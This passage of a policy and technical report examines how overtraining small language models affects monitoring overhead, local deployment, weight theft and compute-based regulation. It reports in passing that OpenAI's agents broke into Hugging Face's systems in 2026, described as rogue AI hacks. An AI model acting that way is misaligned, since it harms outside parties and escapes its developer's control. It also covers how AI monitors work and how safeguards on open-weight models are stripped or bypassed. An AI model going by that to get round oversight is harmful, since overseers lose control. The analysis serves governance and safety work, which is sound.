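Engels and colleagues measured the gap between a monitor and the model it oversees in ratings, and a ratio of parameter counts is not a substitute. The 190-billion-parameter compute-optimal model has about 24 times as many parameters as an 8-billion-parameter monitor, while the 65-billion-parameter overtrained model has only about 8 times as many. By predicted loss, the two larger models are equally capable, so the monitor faces about the same gap with either. A developer who compared parameter counts would wrongly conclude that the overtrained model is much easier to oversee.

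The ratio is misleading for monitors too. Capability density has risen so quickly that a new 8-billion-parameter monitor can be far more capable than one from two years earlier. Special training also helps. In Guan, Chen and Pan's tests, a specially trained 4-billion-parameter monitor identified harmful responses almost perfectly, even though it was an eighth of the size of the model it monitored. But the same monitor could fail to find a deliberate flaw in a program, which is much harder than recognizing openly harmful text.

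### Overtraining the monitor

A monitor that reads all of a service's traffic processes so many tokens that overtraining it is worthwhile. An 8-billion-parameter monitor trained on as much text as Llama 3 8B would match the predicted loss of a compute-optimal monitor with about 34 billion parameters. The compute-optimal monitor would add 52 percent to the compute needed to run the 65-billion-parameter model, while the overtrained monitor would add 12 percent.

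Overtraining both the monitor and the deployed model can therefore cancel the disadvantage of deploying a small model. A compute-optimal 34-billion-parameter monitor adds 18 percent to the compute needed to run the compute-optimal 190-billion-parameter model. The overtrained pair has about the same predicted abilities and an overhead of 12 percent. This comparison is a rough estimate based on pretraining loss.

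Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared probes with small classifiers trained on amounts of data proportional to their size. They similarly note that training on much more data, or distilling from a larger model, might make small separate monitors the better choice.

Even with overtraining, a small monitor can hold fewer obscure facts than a large one, so it might not recognize a rare chemical or an unusual technique as dangerous, even if it reasons just as well. Developers could give it reference documents, which would give it more tokens to read, or send unfamiliar technical content to a larger monitor.

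## How do small capable models change who can run, copy or steal them?

Overtraining lets a smaller model reach a given level of ability, so the model can run on cheaper hardware. More people can then run it on their own computers, which the developer doesn't control and so can't monitor. A smaller model is also easier to steal because its file is smaller, and the owner of a large cluster can run more copies of it at once.

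### What fits on which hardware

A parameter stored in 16 bits takes up 2 bytes, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 gigabytes (GB) of memory, and one with 8 billion needs 16 GB. Rounding each parameter to 4 bits shrinks the 8-billion-parameter model to slightly more than 4 GB. The table uses Epoch AI's assumption of 0.54 bytes per rounded parameter. It covers gaming cards with 24 or 32 GB of memory, data-center chips with 80 GB, and Apple's largest laptop, with 128 GB.

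| Parameters | At 16 bits | At 4 bits | Hardware for 16 bits | Hardware for 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | 24 GB gaming card | Ordinary laptop |
| 34 billion | 68 GB | 18 GB | One data-center chip | 32 GB gaming card |
| 65 billion | 130 GB | 35 GB | Two data-center chips | One data-center chip or the 128 GB laptop |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 38 GB | Two data-center chips | One data-center chip or the 128 GB laptop |
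| 190 billion | 380 GB | 103 GB | At least five data-center chips | Two data-center chips or, barely, the 128 GB laptop |
| 290 billion | 580 GB | 157 GB | Eight data-center chips | Three data-center chips |

By the refitted loss law, a compute-optimal model needs about 34 billion parameters to match the overtrained Llama 3 8B. At 16 bits per parameter, the larger model needs a data-center chip, while Llama 3 8B runs on a gaming card. At 4 bits, a gaming card is enough for the larger model, and Llama 3 8B can run on an ordinary laptop.

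A computer also needs memory for the software that runs the model and for the cache, which stores a record of the conversation so far. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, a 24 GB card has room for 14.6 GB of parameters, 7.1 GB of cache and 2.1 GB of software, so the largest model that fits has about 27 billion parameters. A 32 GB card can fit a model with about 40 billion.

Those limits assume a conversation of 8,000 tokens. Some reasoning models write 20,000 tokens on average, and Epoch AI estimates that the cache for that many tokens takes up about 16 GB. That would leave room for only about 11 billion parameters on the smaller card and 25 billion on the larger one, although some techniques make the cache smaller.

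Memory also limits speed. A laptop has to read all of a dense model's parameters from memory for each token it writes. The current 128 GB laptop can read 614 GB a second, according to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026). At 4 bits, it could write at most 17 tokens a second with the 65-billion-parameter model and 6 with the 190-billion-parameter model. Real speeds are lower, and they fall by another 30 to 50 percent in conversations longer than about 10,000 tokens.

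A mixture-of-experts model reads only its active parameters for each token, so it generates text faster than a dense model of the same total size. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for each token. A volunteer compressed it to 81 GB by storing most of its parameters in about 2 bits each, and it runs on the same laptop at a usable speed. Overtraining is therefore only one of several ways to get a capable model running on a personal computer.

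### The lag on a gaming card

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models that fit on one gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 trailed the best models of any kind by 6 to 12 months. Researchers fitted one trend line to the scores of the strongest models within the memory limits and another to those of the leading models, then measured the average distance between the lines in months.

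The lag was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro and 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond. It was 12.4 months on LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), where people vote between two models' answers. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be longer. LM Arena is the only one of the four without fixed questions, so its longer lag fits that warning, though voters may also prefer larger models for other reasons.

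Epoch AI has not published an update with the same method, but newer scores suggest a similar lag. According to Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026), Google's Gemma 4 31B matched GPT-5 at low reasoning effort on the firm's index, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B matched it at medium effort. Gemma 4 31B came out eight months after GPT-5, and its lag behind GPT-5 at full effort was probably longer.

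Epoch AI's own index of general capability gives a somewhat longer lag. A hosted version of Alibaba's 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, released in February 2026, scores 144.9 on it. That is between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0), released a year earlier, and OpenAI's o3 (147.3), released ten months earlier. The uncertainty ranges of all three scores overlap.

The small models matched GPT-5's overall score with a different mix of abilities. Qwen3.5 27B scored 55 on a group of agent tasks, while GPT-5 at medium effort scored 46. But on a test of factual knowledge that penalizes wrong answers, Qwen scored −42 and GPT-5 scored −10. Li's probes likewise showed that small models gain skills much faster than they gain obscure facts.

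By August 2026, a model that fits on a gaming card had nearly caught up with the largest open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. It was one point behind models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters, according to Willison (2026), *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Artificial Analysis has since replaced the index with a harder version, on which the model scores 20 (*Qwen3.8 27B*), so the two scores can't be compared. On the new index, it takes 28.8 minutes per task, while the median for comparable models is 15.6, and it writes more than they do.

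Scores like these usually come from the full-precision model on a data-center chip. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* estimates that a 4-bit copy of a dense model typically scores 1 to 3 points lower. The difference may be larger in everyday work. In *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, Ellis (2026) describes running Qwen models with 27 and 35 billion parameters at a small software company. The graphics card paid for itself within two or three months, but Ellis doesn't trust the models to work unsupervised. They sometimes got stuck in endless loops or made things up, mostly when compressed to fit a consumer card. This is one user's experience, but it concerns reliability over long tasks, which short benchmark questions barely test.

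### The lag of open-weight models of any size

Anyone who can rent a server can run models too large for a gaming card. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models of any size had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, researchers took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average capability gap was 8 points on Epoch AI's index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

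The estimate depends on what counts as catching up. If the open-weight model has to score higher than the closed one, instead of being statistically indistinguishable from it, the lag grows to six months. The real lag may be even longer, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and developers of closed models don't always release their strongest models.

Estimates of the lag are similar or slightly longer for cyberattacks. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives that figure for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in October 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the underlying scores. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on the cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171 by October. Some of the scores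 rest on only a few tests.

AISI ran its own tests on an earlier model, GLM-5.2. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag behind the frontier of four months on 70 short tasks and just under seven months on simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. The longer tasks are closer to a real attack, but AISI considers the evidence from them weaker because there were fewer of them and the networks had no active defenders. The lag had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, also concluded that GLM-5.2 was significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models.

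GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters and would need about 400 GB of memory even at 4 bits per parameter. The cyber estimates therefore describe what someone with a server can do, with no separate figure for models that fit on a gaming graphics card. Low prices also widen access to large models. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI calculated that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek-V4-Pro cost $0.28.

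### Beyond the developer's reach

When a developer runs a model on its own servers, it can watch for misuse, ban users, fix safeguards that fail, and withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights (the model's trained parameters) permanently gives up these options for every copy run elsewhere. The classifiers and probes that make monitoring more efficient don't help with those copies, because whoever runs the model can leave them out.

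A downloaded model keeps its refusal training, but AISI notes that anyone with the weights can often undo it easily. Even fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusals in several experiments. AISI met little resistance from safeguards when it tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Anthropic tested the successor model, GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model could build complete software exploits without human help, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in this comparison, but AISI's experience with the earlier model is consistent with its findings.

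Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer control the model or monitor its users. The model's size then affects how many people can avoid all oversight. Most users of a 753-billion-parameter model have to go through a hosting company, which could monitor them, but someone with a gaming card can run a 27-billion-parameter model without a host. Overtraining makes it easier for people to run models themselves.

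Running a model locally also has benefits. A clinic or law firm can analyze confidential files without sending them to another company. Users can adapt the model to their work, and nobody can change it or switch it off without their consent. They pay only for the hardware and electricity to run it.

Many kinds of safety research, including some at AISI, require access to model weights. Most of the experiments on fine-tuning, rounding and memorization described above used open models with at most a few billion parameters, because a university group can afford to train and modify those. Small models make independent research easier, although the largest models may behave differently.

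Defenders can use open-weight models too. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article replies that attackers adapt faster than defenders such as hospitals, since a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week.

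Polls listed in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found no detectable increase between June and September 2026 in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident. But three months is a short time, and such polls would miss most attacks on companies.

### How many copies a developer can run

Training a model takes about 6ND operations, and running it takes about 2N for each token. If a developer uses as much compute to run a model as it used to train it, the number of tokens it can process is

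6ND / 2N = 3D

The developer can generate three tokens for every token in the training data, whatever the model's size, because the size cancels out. The same holds for a mixture-of-experts model if N is the number of active parameters.

The compute-optimal model trained with 10^25 FLOP has 290 billion parameters and could generate about 17 trillion tokens with that same amount of compute. The overtrained model with the same training budget has 65 billion parameters and could generate about 77 trillion. A compute-optimal model with the same predicted loss as the overtrained one has 190 billion parameters and could generate 26 trillion tokens, so at equal capability the overtrained model produces 2.9 times as much text with the same compute.

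Suppose training took 100 days and the developer then uses the whole cluster to run the model. If the chips work as efficiently as they did in training, and each copy writes 50 tokens a second, the cluster can run the following numbers of copies at once:

| Model | Tokens from 10^25 FLOP | Copies at once |
|---|---|---|
| Overtrained, 65 billion | 77 trillion | 180,000 |
| Compute-optimal, same loss, 190 billion | 26 trillion | 61,000 |
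| Compute-optimal, same budget, 290 billion | 17 trillion | 40,000 |

A developer that has just trained a model could therefore run a very large number of copies at once, for instance to find software flaws or do AI research. Overtraining increases that number. But more text doesn't always mean more finished work. If the 65-billion-parameter model has to write five times as much as the 190-billion-parameter model to solve the same problem, its 180,000 copies solve fewer problems per day than the larger model's 61,000.

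Limited memory reduces all these figures. Copies on the same server can share one set of parameters, but each needs its own cache. On an 80 GB chip, the 65-billion-parameter model at 4 bits leaves about 45 GB free. With Epoch AI's cache sizes, that holds six conversations of 8,000 tokens or two of 20,000. Chips are also less efficient at generating text than at training. If generation were a fifth as efficient, the overtrained model's 180,000 copies would fall to 36,000.

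Better chips and software can further raise the number of copies a developer can run. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while its computing power grew 2.6-fold. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief* that inference performance can improve much more than you would expect from the number of operations per second. The 3D formula is therefore better for comparing two models on the same hardware than for predicting how many copies a developer will run.

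Only people with large clusters can run large numbers of copies. At 17 tokens a second, the 128 GB laptop would need about 140,000 years to generate 77 trillion tokens with the 65-billion-parameter model. Someone who downloads or steals a small model gets its abilities but not the computing power needed to run many copies.

### A smaller file is easier to steal

A developer that keeps its model's weights private loses control of the model if someone steals them. In May 2025, Anthropic activated stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, for Claude Opus 4. Its announcement, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, describes more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at capable attackers who don't work for a state. One of them limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are a very large file, a low enough limit would give the security team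 time to notice and stop a theft.

This defense gets weaker as models get smaller, because the time needed to copy out the weights is the file size divided by the permitted rate. With an illustrative limit of 10 GB a day, copying out the 16-bit weights would take 58 days for the 290-billion-parameter model, 38 days for the 190-billion one and 13 days for the 65-billion one. If the developer keeps 4-bit versions on its servers, the times fall to 16, 10 and 3.5 days. To protect the overtrained model for as long as the compute-optimal one of equal ability, the developer would have to set the limit 2.9 times lower.

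A developer can lower the limit on outgoing data only so far, because a service has to send its answers to users. At about 4.6 bytes per token, a service that generates 10 billion tokens a day sends out 46 GB of text daily. That is less than a tenth of the size of the 290-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, but more than the size of the 65-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. A single cap on all outgoing data would therefore give a small, popular model little protection. The developer would need a much stricter limit for the machines that store the weights than for the channel that carries the answers.

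Other defenses depend less on file size and protect a 130 GB file about as well as a 580 GB one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, identifies 38 kinds of attack and defines five levels of security, from one meant to stop amateurs to one meant to withstand the most capable states. The report recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, letting fewer people access them, and preparing for threats from insiders.

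A small model can make the first of these recommendations harder to follow. Because it runs on modest hardware, a developer may want to place copies in many data centers, or on customers' machines, to give faster answers. The developer would then have more locations to protect.

A small model is also more useful to a thief with few resources. Someone who stole the 65-billion-parameter model could run it at 4 bits on a single laptop, while the 290-billion-parameter model would need a small server. A state or a large company could run either. How long a stolen model stays valuable depends on how soon people can download something equally good. If open-weight models keep trailing by four to seven months, a thief gains only a few months' lead, unless the developer had judged the stolen model too dangerous to release.

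## Do rules based on training compute catch overtrained models?

Several laws identify powerful AI models by the amount of compute used to train them. Overtraining raises the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so an overtrained model is more likely to fall under these laws than a compute-optimal model of equal capability. Overtraining mostly doesn't help developers stay below a compute threshold, contrary to a common claim. Distillation, better algorithms and heavy use of inference compute weaken the thresholds much more than overtraining does.

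### The thresholds in force

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. According to Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, the developer of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, track serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity. The European Commission can also change the threshold, or decide that a model below it poses systemic risk because of its capabilities. About 20 models appeared to exceed the threshold at the end of 2024.

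California's law, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. According to the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Under the definitions in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, a company counts as a frontier developer as soon as it starts a run that it intends to take past the threshold.

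The heavier duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a transparency report for each model they release. Smaller frontier developers need to publish only a high-level transparency report, according to a bill analysis from the California State Assembly. The bill prescribed no particular standards and only required developers to explain what they do, according to the same analysis. That may change, since the state announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight in November 2026 (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

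AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a training cost threshold of $100 million. It also covered models distilled from those above the thresholds, if the distillation cost more than $5 million. The governor signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would bring it closer to California's law, so those cost figures may no longer apply.

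The United States has no federal threshold in force. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but President Trump's administration revoked it in January 2025.

### Same compute, same treatment

With 10^25 FLOP, a developer can train a 290-billion-parameter model on 5.8 trillion tokens or a 65-billion-parameter model on 26 trillion. Both are at the EU's threshold, and a little more training would put either one over it. The smaller model takes less than a quarter of the compute to run and fits on cheaper hardware, but a training-compute threshold doesn't reflect either difference.

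The threshold is stricter on the overtrained model than on a compute-optimal model of equal capability. The compute-optimal model with the same predicted loss has 190 billion parameters and takes 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, less than half the EU's limit.

A developer who wants the most capable model under 10^25 FLOP would therefore do best not to overtrain. By the refitted loss law, a model trained on 400 tokens per parameter would need about 100 billion parameters, 40 trillion tokens and 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP to match the 290-billion-parameter model. So a threshold gives developers near it a small incentive to build larger models, although the cost of running them favors smaller ones.

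Overtraining would evade a rule based on parameter counts, and there is one way it could also evade a rule based on training compute. When Roberts and colleagues allowed for repeated sampling, overtrained models beat compute-optimal ones with the same training compute and inference budget. An overtrained model could therefore reach a given pass@k with less training compute, and might stay below a threshold that the compute-optimal model would cross. This applies only to tasks where someone can check the answers, and the experiments used very small models.

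### Why small models stay below the line anyway

Most heavily overtrained models that developers have released are still below 10^25 FLOP. The table lists their pretraining compute, estimated as 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 12 billion | 25 trillion | 1.8 × 10^24 |
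| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| GLM-5 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |

Only Llama 3.1 405B is clearly above the EU's threshold of 10^25, and it has by far the lowest ratio of training tokens to active parameters. None of the models reaches California's threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is within 3 percent of the EU's threshold, and the estimate leaves out attention and post-training, so its total compute may well be above the threshold.

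Overtraining moved Llama 3 8B closer to the threshold, so it doesn't explain why the model falls below it. A compute-optimal model with the same predicted loss would have taken about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a fifth of the compute used to train Llama 3 8B. The model's training compute was still 14 times below the threshold because reaching its level of capability takes little compute with either approach.

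The limited supply of text also keeps small models below the compute thresholds. A model trained on 36 trillion tokens, the amount Alibaba used for Qwen 3, needs at least 46 billion active parameters to reach 10^25 FLOP and about 460 billion to reach 10^26. An 8-billion-parameter model would need 208 trillion tokens to reach 10^25. A dense model that fits on a gaming graphics card will therefore almost never cross a threshold through pretraining alone, however capable it becomes.

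### How to count a teacher

Making a distilled student model takes compute to train and run its teacher, as well as to train the student itself. Whether the student crosses a threshold can depend on how much of the teacher's compute the law includes.

Suppose a developer trains a 300-billion-parameter teacher on 5 trillion tokens, then trains a 30-billion-parameter student on 15 trillion tokens. The teacher processes all of the student's training text to supply probabilities for the student to imitate.

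| What counts toward the student's total | Compute |
|---|---|
| The student's own training | 2.7 × 10^24 |
| Also running the teacher | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Also training the teacher | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The teacher took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is below the EU's threshold. If only the student's own training counts, the student is below the threshold too, and the developer has two unregulated models despite using twice the threshold in total.

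The AI Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, include the generation of synthetic data in a model's cumulative compute. This suggests that the compute a teacher model uses to generate training text should count. But Pistillo and Villalobos found that the act is unclear about whether reusing a model counts when the starting model is below the threshold. They recommend that regulators account for developers needing up to about ten times less compute when they build on an existing model. In the example above, multiplying the student's own compute by ten gives 2.7 × 10^25, well above the threshold.

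Even a clear rule would be hard to apply when a company distills a competitor's closed model, because the company knows how much text it bought but not how much compute was used to train the model or generate the text. New York's 2025 bill avoided part of this problem by using the cost of the distillation as its test.

### Later training and larger versions

A developer could also train a model to just below a threshold and then improve it with more training. California's law and the EU's cumulative total both include later training, so a developer who overtrains a model in stages can't count each stage separately. The 2023 executive order was unclear on this point. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute. They based this on a finding that fine-tuning begins to raise performance by a statistically significant amount,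 about 2 percent, when it uses 14.4 percent of the original compute.

If another company does the later training, rules also need to specify who is responsible for the resulting model. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification used more than a third as much compute as the original training. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models fine-tuned from a covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

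Developers can also expand a trained model by adding parameters and continuing to train it. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this takes 20 to 76 percent less compute than training from scratch. A model that would take 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP from scratch might then take between 2.9 × 10^24 and 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold. They recommend that regulators factor this saving into the total.

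### The same capability for less compute every year

Better algorithms weaken a fixed threshold even if nobody tries to avoid it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today will take 1.7 × 10^24 in a year and 2.8 × 10^23 in two.

Overtraining has a small effect by comparison. Training on 400 tokens per parameter instead of 20 takes about 2.3 times as much compute to reach the same loss. Progress that cuts the compute needed sixfold a year offsets that increase in less than six months.

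The gains may be smaller in smaller training runs. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help little or even hurt in small training runs, and become more useful as training compute grows. So a sixfold average for leading developers could overstate how quickly a developer far below the threshold catches up.

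The training compute of leading systems is also growing, and doubles about every six months according to an estimate cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). A fixed threshold therefore covers more models over time, while a given dangerous capability becomes easier to reach below it. The first trend is a reason to raise the threshold, and the second is a reason to lower it. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP with regular reviews, which would exempt more developers but let more capable models through.

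The Commission may adjust the threshold to account for better algorithms, but the act sets no formula. In California, the Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to update the definitions. Its first report is due by January 1, 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

### Most of 2026's Claude models are under 10^26

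In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, stated that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that these included models that set new benchmark records. Kaplan attributes this efficiency to rapid algorithmic progress and argues that training compute is no longer a sufficient guide to what a model can do.

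*backslashN's Shortform* (2026) passes on a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. So Anthropic didn't get below 10^26 by leaving out the later training stages that California's law counts.

California's definition of a "frontier model" excludes models trained with less than 10^26 operations. Anthropic probably still qualifies as a frontier developer, because one model above that threshold is enough. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guesses that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceed it. But duties that apply to each frontier model separately wouldn't cover the Claude models below the threshold. If the EU raised its own threshold to 10^26, its presumption of systemic risk would no longer cover them either.

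Nesov also guesses that Claude Fable 5.2 is an overtrained version of Fable 5.0. Outsiders can't check this. If some of the models below 10^26 FLOP are overtrained too, compute-optimal models of equal capability would have taken even less compute to train.

The disclosure is also relevant to a dispute over where to set a possible federal threshold. David Sacks, a former adviser to the Trump administration, objected in November that a proposed limit of 10^25 FLOP would burden smaller developers, partly because it is about 100 times below the compute used for leading models, which EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* puts at roughly 10^27. By Kaplan's account, most of this year's Claude models used less than ten times the proposed limit, and some may fall below it.

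### Ord on inference

A training threshold assumes that training largely determines what a model can do. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that this assumption fails once a model can use much more compute for each answer, by reasoning for longer or making many attempts. Earlier research suggested that ten times as much inference compute often improves performance as much as three to ten times as much pretraining. Ord turns this into a rule of thumb:

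effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

If a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times the usual inference compute, which is four orders of magnitude (factors of ten), the rule gives an exponent of 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. The model would perform about as well as one trained with 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10^27. Its training compute would be a tenth of the EU's threshold, but it would perform like a model far above California's.

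Few users could afford this for every question, but they could for a handful of important ones. The bigger limitation is that many methods stop improving long before they reach 10,000 times the usual compute. Ord expected developers to keep raising that limit, since OpenAI's o3 had already made use of 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate a similar exchange rate, with 100 to 1,000 times the optimal inference compute usually reducing training compute by a factor of about 100. For math and coding, increasing inference compute by a factor of 100,000 to a million reduces training compute by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

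Overtraining reduces the compute this route takes. With 10^24 FLOP of training compute, the compute-optimal model has about 91 billion parameters and the model trained on 400 tokens per parameter has about 20 billion. If an answer normally takes 1,000 tokens, using 10,000 times as many means processing 10 million. That takes 1.8 × 10^18 operations with the larger model and 4 × 10^17 with the smaller one. The law counts all of the overtrained model's training compute but ignores the compute used to run it, and with the same amount of that compute, users can process about 4.5 times as many tokens as they could with the compute-optimal model.

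Regulators could add inference compute to the total, as Pistillo and Villalobos recommend. Ord sees a difficulty with this, because existing thresholds are meant to identify dangerous models, whereas one that included inference would depend on how someone uses a model. The same downloaded model could then be exempt on one computer and regulated on another.

Ord tentatively proposes a two-part threshold instead. It would cover every system with more than 10^26 FLOP of pretraining, and also systems above a lower limit, such as 10^24, if post-training has taught them to benefit from large amounts of inference. Ord concedes that this rule is more complicated and its boundary less clear. It would also cover far more models, including some that run on a laptop, because a model trained on 36 trillion tokens needs only about 4.6 billion active parameters to exceed 10^24 FLOP.

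A cumulative compute threshold can count the extra inference if a company uses it to write synthetic data for training its next model, because that compute becomes part of the next model's development. No existing threshold counts the inference customers use after release.

### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of thresholds argue that compute picks out a few models worth a closer look and spares the developers of other models the expense. They don't claim that it measures danger accurately. Developers plan their compute before a run begins, so a threshold can apply before there is a finished model to test. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviews both sides and concludes that thresholds are useful for initial screening but are not sufficient regulation on their own.

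This reply works better for the EU's law than for California's. The EU's threshold only creates a presumption, and the Commission can add a capable model that falls below it. California's definition of a frontier model depends on compute alone, so including such a model would require changing the law.

A filter also has to miss few of the models that matter. It was plausible that a compute threshold would do this when the strongest models also used the most training compute, but it is less plausible if many leading models are below 10^26 FLOP. Regulators would also find the compute figures hard to check. Ansari points out in the earlier paper that the EU and US rules both relied on developers' own reports, with no independent technical way to verify them.

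Even a well-placed threshold only determines which developers have duties. California's law did not cover the 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, as Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

### Other triggers

The table compares how different triggers would treat the 65-billion-parameter overtrained model and its two compute-optimal counterparts.

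| Trigger | Against 290 billion, same training compute | Against 190 billion, same predicted loss | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Same treatment | Overtrained model caught first | Better algorithms, distillation, inference |
| Parameter count | Larger model caught first | Larger model caught first | Small capable models |
| Pretraining loss | Nearly the same | Same treatment | Gains from reinforcement learning |
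| Tests of the finished model | Nearly the same | Same treatment | Abilities the tests fail to bring out |
| Inference compute per token | Larger model caught first | Larger model caught first | Many tokens from a small model |
| Developer's revenue | No difference | No difference | Small companies with strong models |

OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed in November 2026 that developers agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. Loss has an advantage over compute because a limit based on it accounts for better algorithms and applies equally to two equally good pretrained models, however their developers divided the compute. A staff member of the evaluation group METR, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), considers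 loss much better than compute alone for this reason.

Kaplan (2026), replying to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, which can make a model much more capable. Radar Digital gives examples from Anthropic's internal capability index. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Comparisons between companies are rough because the companies measure loss on different datasets and the index scores come from different test settings. Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment risks.

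Developers could also manipulate the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model could surely be very capable without using the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so it would look weaker than it is. They still support loss limits as one part of a larger system.

Kaplan would combine measurements of the finished model's capabilities, its ability to escape monitoring, and how much of the company's work on new systems AI does. Independent evaluators would have access to the company's internal processes. These tests would treat an overtrained model and a compute-optimal one alike if the two models could do the same things. But the tests take more work than counting training operations, and they can miss an ability that a user later brings out with better prompts, more attempts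 or access to documents.

Triggers based on a developer's size are easier to apply. California already combines revenue with compute. A Michigan bill has no compute threshold and covers any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. Large developers can't avoid a test of total spending by using distillation, more efficient algorithms or a different balance of parameters and text. But such a test misses a small company that builds on someone else's open-weight model.

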